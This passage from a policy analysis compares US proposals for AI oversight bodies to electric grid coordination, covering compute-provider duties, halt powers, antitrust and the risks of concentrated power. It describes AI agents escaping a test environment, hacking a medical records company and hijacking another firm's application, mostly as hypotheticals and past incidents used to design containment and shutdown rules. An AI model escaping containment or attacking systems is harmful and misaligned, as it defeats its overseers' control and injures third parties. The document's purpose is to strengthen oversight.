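Thomas reports that Google published a version named FARO in June, and that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the administration was considering a similar regulator at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan for it, which would have put it under the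 SEC. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's idea. Companies may like it partly because they would help write the rules.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues compare a compute provider, which runs data centers, to a bank, which has to check who its customers are, keep records of their transactions and refuse some of them. Under their proposal, a provider would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and restrict those who break the rules.

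They judged the technical side in 2024. Providers could already identify customers and suspend accounts, and could probably tell whether a large job was training a model or running a finished one. They could also estimate its size:

total calculations = number of chips × useful calculations per second per chip × seconds

If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they reach Thomas's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. But if a developer rents half the chips from one provider and half from another, each provider counts only 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend standard reports that someone can add up across providers. Separate utilities could miss a shared overload in the same way.

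Splitting a job may be harder than the example suggests, because in 2024 training a large model required chips in one place. Agents, however, can run on chips in different places, and a group of them can do harm with far less computing than training a model requires, so a rule based on the amount of computing could miss them.

Providers would have to look at a customer's code and data to verify what data the customer used or which safety tests it ran. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts while keeping the rest secret. They also found that a provider would need the same kind of access to reliably cut off one misbehaving model.

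### Objections to a single AI regulator

The Cato Institute argues that Congress should not copy FINRA to regulate AI. Its first objection is that the Constitution generally bars Congress from giving a private body power to coerce companies unless public officials keep the final say. If a private AI regulator could keep a model off the market, courts would probably require close government supervision, and the approvals and appeals could make the regulator as slow as the government agency it was meant to improve on.

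Cato's second objection is that government control over AI self-regulation is likely to grow, as it did in securities, especially if one body sets standards, investigates, judges disputes and imposes penalties. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. After self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Cato would prefer several specialized private bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks, each under the federal agency that already covers the subject. The federal testing center would set a common minimum, and only public agencies could block a model or make a final decision.

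Thomas's design partly answers the constitutional objection because the supervisor would approve every rule, and developers could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and salaries of around $1 million for engineers, but doubts it ever would. Cato itself considers some of the drift toward federal control justified. NERC also wrote its first data center rules under a federal deadline, so supervision does not always slow a private body down.

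Cato makes a better case for separating functions than for separating risks. The grid already separates functions. NERC writes standards, FERC approves them, and reliability coordinators give the orders. But if an AI agent escaped from a test, broke into a company and looked for biological data, the incident would fall under several of Cato's specialized bodies at once. Those bodies would have to agree on who was in charge during the emergency, which was a problem for MISO and PJM in 2003.

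Other critics worry that an industry body would have too much power, rather than too little independence from government. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give self-regulation a narrow role alongside public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would also handle competition and data protection.

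### What had become law or policy by December 2026

Congress had not created any of these bodies by early December 2026. The main federal policy was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

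On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud providers, did not sign it.

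States have gone further in binding developers. Crowell & Moring lists state requirements for safety plans and critical incident reports, an Illinois law requiring safety audits, and new California laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. An auditor can find a badly isolated test environment before an accident. But none of these measures lets a state official monitor several developers in real time or coordinate them during an attack.

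In June the Commerce Department also used export controls, which were written for another purpose, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. In November the department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This shows that the government can regulate rented computing, though the rule is meant to control technology rather than coordinate safety.

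Several proposals would give someone a clearer power to halt a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers two bills, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress:

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | When |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
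| **AI Kill Switch Act** | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| **Anthropic's draft** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, but one of its authors was already rewriting it. A federal task force is considering whether to require developers to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

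### Testing the idea function by function

Suppose Congress created an AI safety coordinator, a body that would do for compute providers and model developers what a system operator does for electricity firms. Some of its functions would be much harder to copy from the grid than others:

| Function | On the grid | What an AI version would need | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live visibility** | Meter readings every few seconds | Alerts from developers and usage data from providers | Each firm monitors its own systems |
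| **Agreed safety limit** | The N-1 rule | A limit that an inspector can check | Company policies, with minimum internal standards due in January 2027 |
| **Binding orders** | Instructions that firms must obey with few exceptions | Legal authority over developers and providers | Export controls, used once in June |
| **Emergency curtailment** | Load shedding | A way to stop one job and leave the rest running | Providers can suspend accounts |
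| **Joint planning** | Maintenance schedules and regional plans for new lines | A shared calendar of dangerous tests | Signers of the accord have agreed to meet regularly |
| **Incident analysis** | Required reports and published lessons | Records from every firm involved | State reporting laws and investigations by invitation |
| **Funding and independence** | Charges that FERC approves, and a board independent of traders | A compulsory charge and a board that developers do not control | Auditors that each company hires |

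Live visibility is the hardest function to copy. AI has no measure comparable to the grid's frequency or area control error. Computing use is easy to count but is a poor indicator of danger, and the relevant activity happens inside customers' confidential software. A coordinator would therefore have to rely on the developers' own monitoring. It could require them to pass on any severe alert that they had not explained within 30 minutes, the time limit OpenAI now gives its own staff.

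A developer might still misread an alert, as OpenAI did in June, or decide not to report it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The coordinator would not depend entirely on the developer's judgment if those evaluators could contact it directly.

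The coordinator would also need a safety limit. There is no accepted way to calculate how dangerous a model is, but the N-1 rule does not require operators to calculate the probability of a blackout either. An AI version could require a hazardous test to stay contained after any single safeguard fails. An inspector could check this by switching off one barrier and seeing whether a harmless test program can reach the internet. The contractor mistake that gave several developers' models internet access would have violated this rule, whatever the models did with the access.

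Such a rule would have the same weakness as the N-1 rule had in Ohio, where several lines failed for the same reason. If two barriers each fail independently in 1 test out of 100, both fail in 1 out of 10,000. But if an agent that gets past the first barrier has an even chance of getting past the second, both fail in 1 out of 200. The limit in Anthropic's draft bill, a risk of $1 billion in damage, may justify taking a model off the market, but it is too high for an early warning. None of the incidents that developers had disclosed by early November caused that much damage, according to Baker Botts.

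Binding orders mainly require a statute, and the bills in Congress show that lawmakers can write one. The statute would have to cover providers as well as developers, because a developer may be unable to regain control of its own agents. It would have little effect on a foreign developer using foreign computers. Thomas proposes barring American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless it meets American rules, but he admits that determined individuals could still access it.

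A shutdown order also has to be precise. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, uses 500 for a risky test and runs a service for hospitals on the rest. If everything is in one account, the provider can stop the test only by cutting off the hospitals. Developers could avoid this by running every risky test in a separate account, much as utilities try to spare critical customers during load shedding.

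Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be impossible to curtail. A power plant that disconnects from the grid can no longer affect it, but someone who loses one cloud account can start a copy of the model elsewhere. Thomas suggests a registry of open-weight models that have passed safety tests, and cloud companies could refuse to run any others. This would not stop people from running copies on private computers.

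Antitrust law constrains joint planning because it restricts agreements between competitors. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement, after Amodei called in September for developers to slow down together. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 federal statement that sharing technical details of cyberthreats is unlikely to break the law, but warns that the statement does not settle whether developers can coordinate their pace or release dates.

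A coordinator could therefore begin with plans that do not limit anyone's output. For example, developers could tell it when they intended to test a model's hacking skills with safeguards off, and it could make sure contractors and providers had staff on call. Grid operators coordinate maintenance in a similar way. Agreements on how fast to develop new models are more like regional decisions on what to build, which system operators have also found difficult.

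Incident analysis is easier to copy, because NERC's methods do not depend on physics. Investigators need the right to see each company's logs without an invitation. Companies will fear lawsuits based on the logs, so Congress might have to limit the use of investigators' findings in court and separate investigators from enforcement staff. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed records themselves and hand them over when the law requires it, which would limit how much confidential information the coordinator holds.

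Thomas's levy would give the coordinator a stable income. If companies spent $200 billion a year on computing in the United States, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million, and half of that would be enough to hire 100 engineers at $1 million each. He expects the levy to give any single developer less influence than direct fees would. But the main contributors would be the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, which also develop models. The charge would need to be compulsory, with limits set by law, so that no company could threaten to withhold it. It would also have to count computing that a company supplies to itself, or developers that own their computing would pay less than those that rent it.

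Independence depends at least as much on who sits on the board. Thomas would require a new independent director to win majorities among both the industry directors and the independent ones. That would keep out obvious partisans, but it would also let developers block a director they expected to be strict. PJM's members have used their votes similarly.

### One developer on two clouds

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents computers from two providers and runs a single test with 700 agents on Cloud A and 300 on Cloud B. The agents escape and start breaking into a medical records company.

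| | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical records company** | Attacks from addresses at two clouds | Access to its own systems |
| **Cloud A** | Unusual traffic from one account | 700 agents |
| **Cloud B** | Unusual traffic from one account | 300 agents |
| **Developer** | Everything the agents do, if its monitoring works | All 1,000 agents |

Without a coordinator, the victim complains to each cloud separately. Suppose Cloud A suspends the account after 12 hours, while Cloud B asks for more evidence and takes 30 hours. The developer's staff have not noticed the attack and mistake the first suspension for a billing dispute. After the victim's complaint, the agents run for 17,400 agent-hours (700 × 12 + 300 × 30).

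A rule-maker like NERC could improve this in advance. Its standards might require cloud providers to answer such complaints within 12 hours, which would cut the total to 12,000. They might also require developers to keep an emergency contact on duty, which could help more. But nobody at the rule-maker would be watching that night, and each cloud provider would still decide on its own.

An AI safety coordinator with live authority could act in this order:

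1. Ask both clouds who rents the addresses that the victim reported, and find that the customer is the same.
2. Order the developer to stop the whole test, and tell both clouds to preserve their records.
3. Order the clouds to suspend the test accounts if the developer does not confirm within 15 minutes that the agents have stopped.
4. Send details of the attack to other providers and developers, so that they can look for the same agents.

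If this took three hours, the agents would run for 3,000 agent-hours, 83% fewer than without a coordinator. The times are invented, but the coordinator would save time because it can combine the two clouds' information and needs only one decision to stop all the agents.

Most of the coordinator's advantage disappears if the victim is slow to notice the attack. If the victim takes five days to discover it, the agents have already run for 120,000 agent-hours. The total is then 137,400 agent-hours without the coordinator and 123,000 with it, a reduction of only about 10%. Better monitoring by the developer would help much more. In the Hugging Face case, too, the attack was over before anyone identified the agents.

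The coordinator could also trace the wrong customer, because if the agents had taken over somebody else's application, as they did on Modal, the cloud's records would identify another victim. If some of the agents had moved to a provider abroad, the coordinator could only ask for help. And if the developer owned its data centers and refused the order, no independent cloud company could carry it out instead.

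### The danger of concentrating power

A body that can halt any developer's work would make mistakes. Suppose it receives 1,000 severe alerts a year, of which five are real emergencies. If it orders a halt in 90% of the real emergencies and 2% of the other cases, it will stop four or five emergencies and about 20 harmless jobs. Those mistaken halts may be acceptable if each pauses a test for a few hours, but much less so if each takes a product away from millions of people. The power to pause a test and the power to withdraw a product should therefore have different conditions, and perhaps belong to different bodies.

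The coordinator would also attract attackers. A hacker who gained control of its systems could shut down several companies at once, and a foreign government would want the information it held. The coordinator could reduce both risks by leaving detailed records with the firms and sending its orders to people who can check them, rather than controlling the computers directly. Checking the orders would delay their effect.

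Political abuse is harder to prevent. When a grid operator orders a plant to reduce output, engineers can later check the order against the flows and limits. An order to stop an AI model would depend more on judgment, and an official could use that power to punish a company or favor its rival. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Sitaraman and another legal scholar, Timothy Meyer, who argue that direct regulation by presidents is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. Thomas would insulate his industry body by letting only its own board remove directors, but a body that answers to nobody outside the industry could also abuse its power.

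Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before any halt. This would protect strongly against abuse but could be too slow for an attack in progress. In the two-cloud example, a 24-hour hearing would end 12 hours after Cloud A had acted alone. Congress could instead let the coordinator pause a test for, say, 48 hours if it recorded its reasons, and require a court's approval for any longer halt. The coordinator could still abuse this power by ordering repeated short pauses, so the law would need to limit them.

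Power over AI developers is already concentrated without a coordinator. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can suspend the developers that rent from them, sometimes while selling competing models, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic without a law designed for AI emergencies. A coordinator limited to short, recorded pauses would have less discretion than the cloud companies or the department, but one that also licensed models, judged violations and set the pace of development would have far more. The grid's record offers little support for giving one body all of those jobs.
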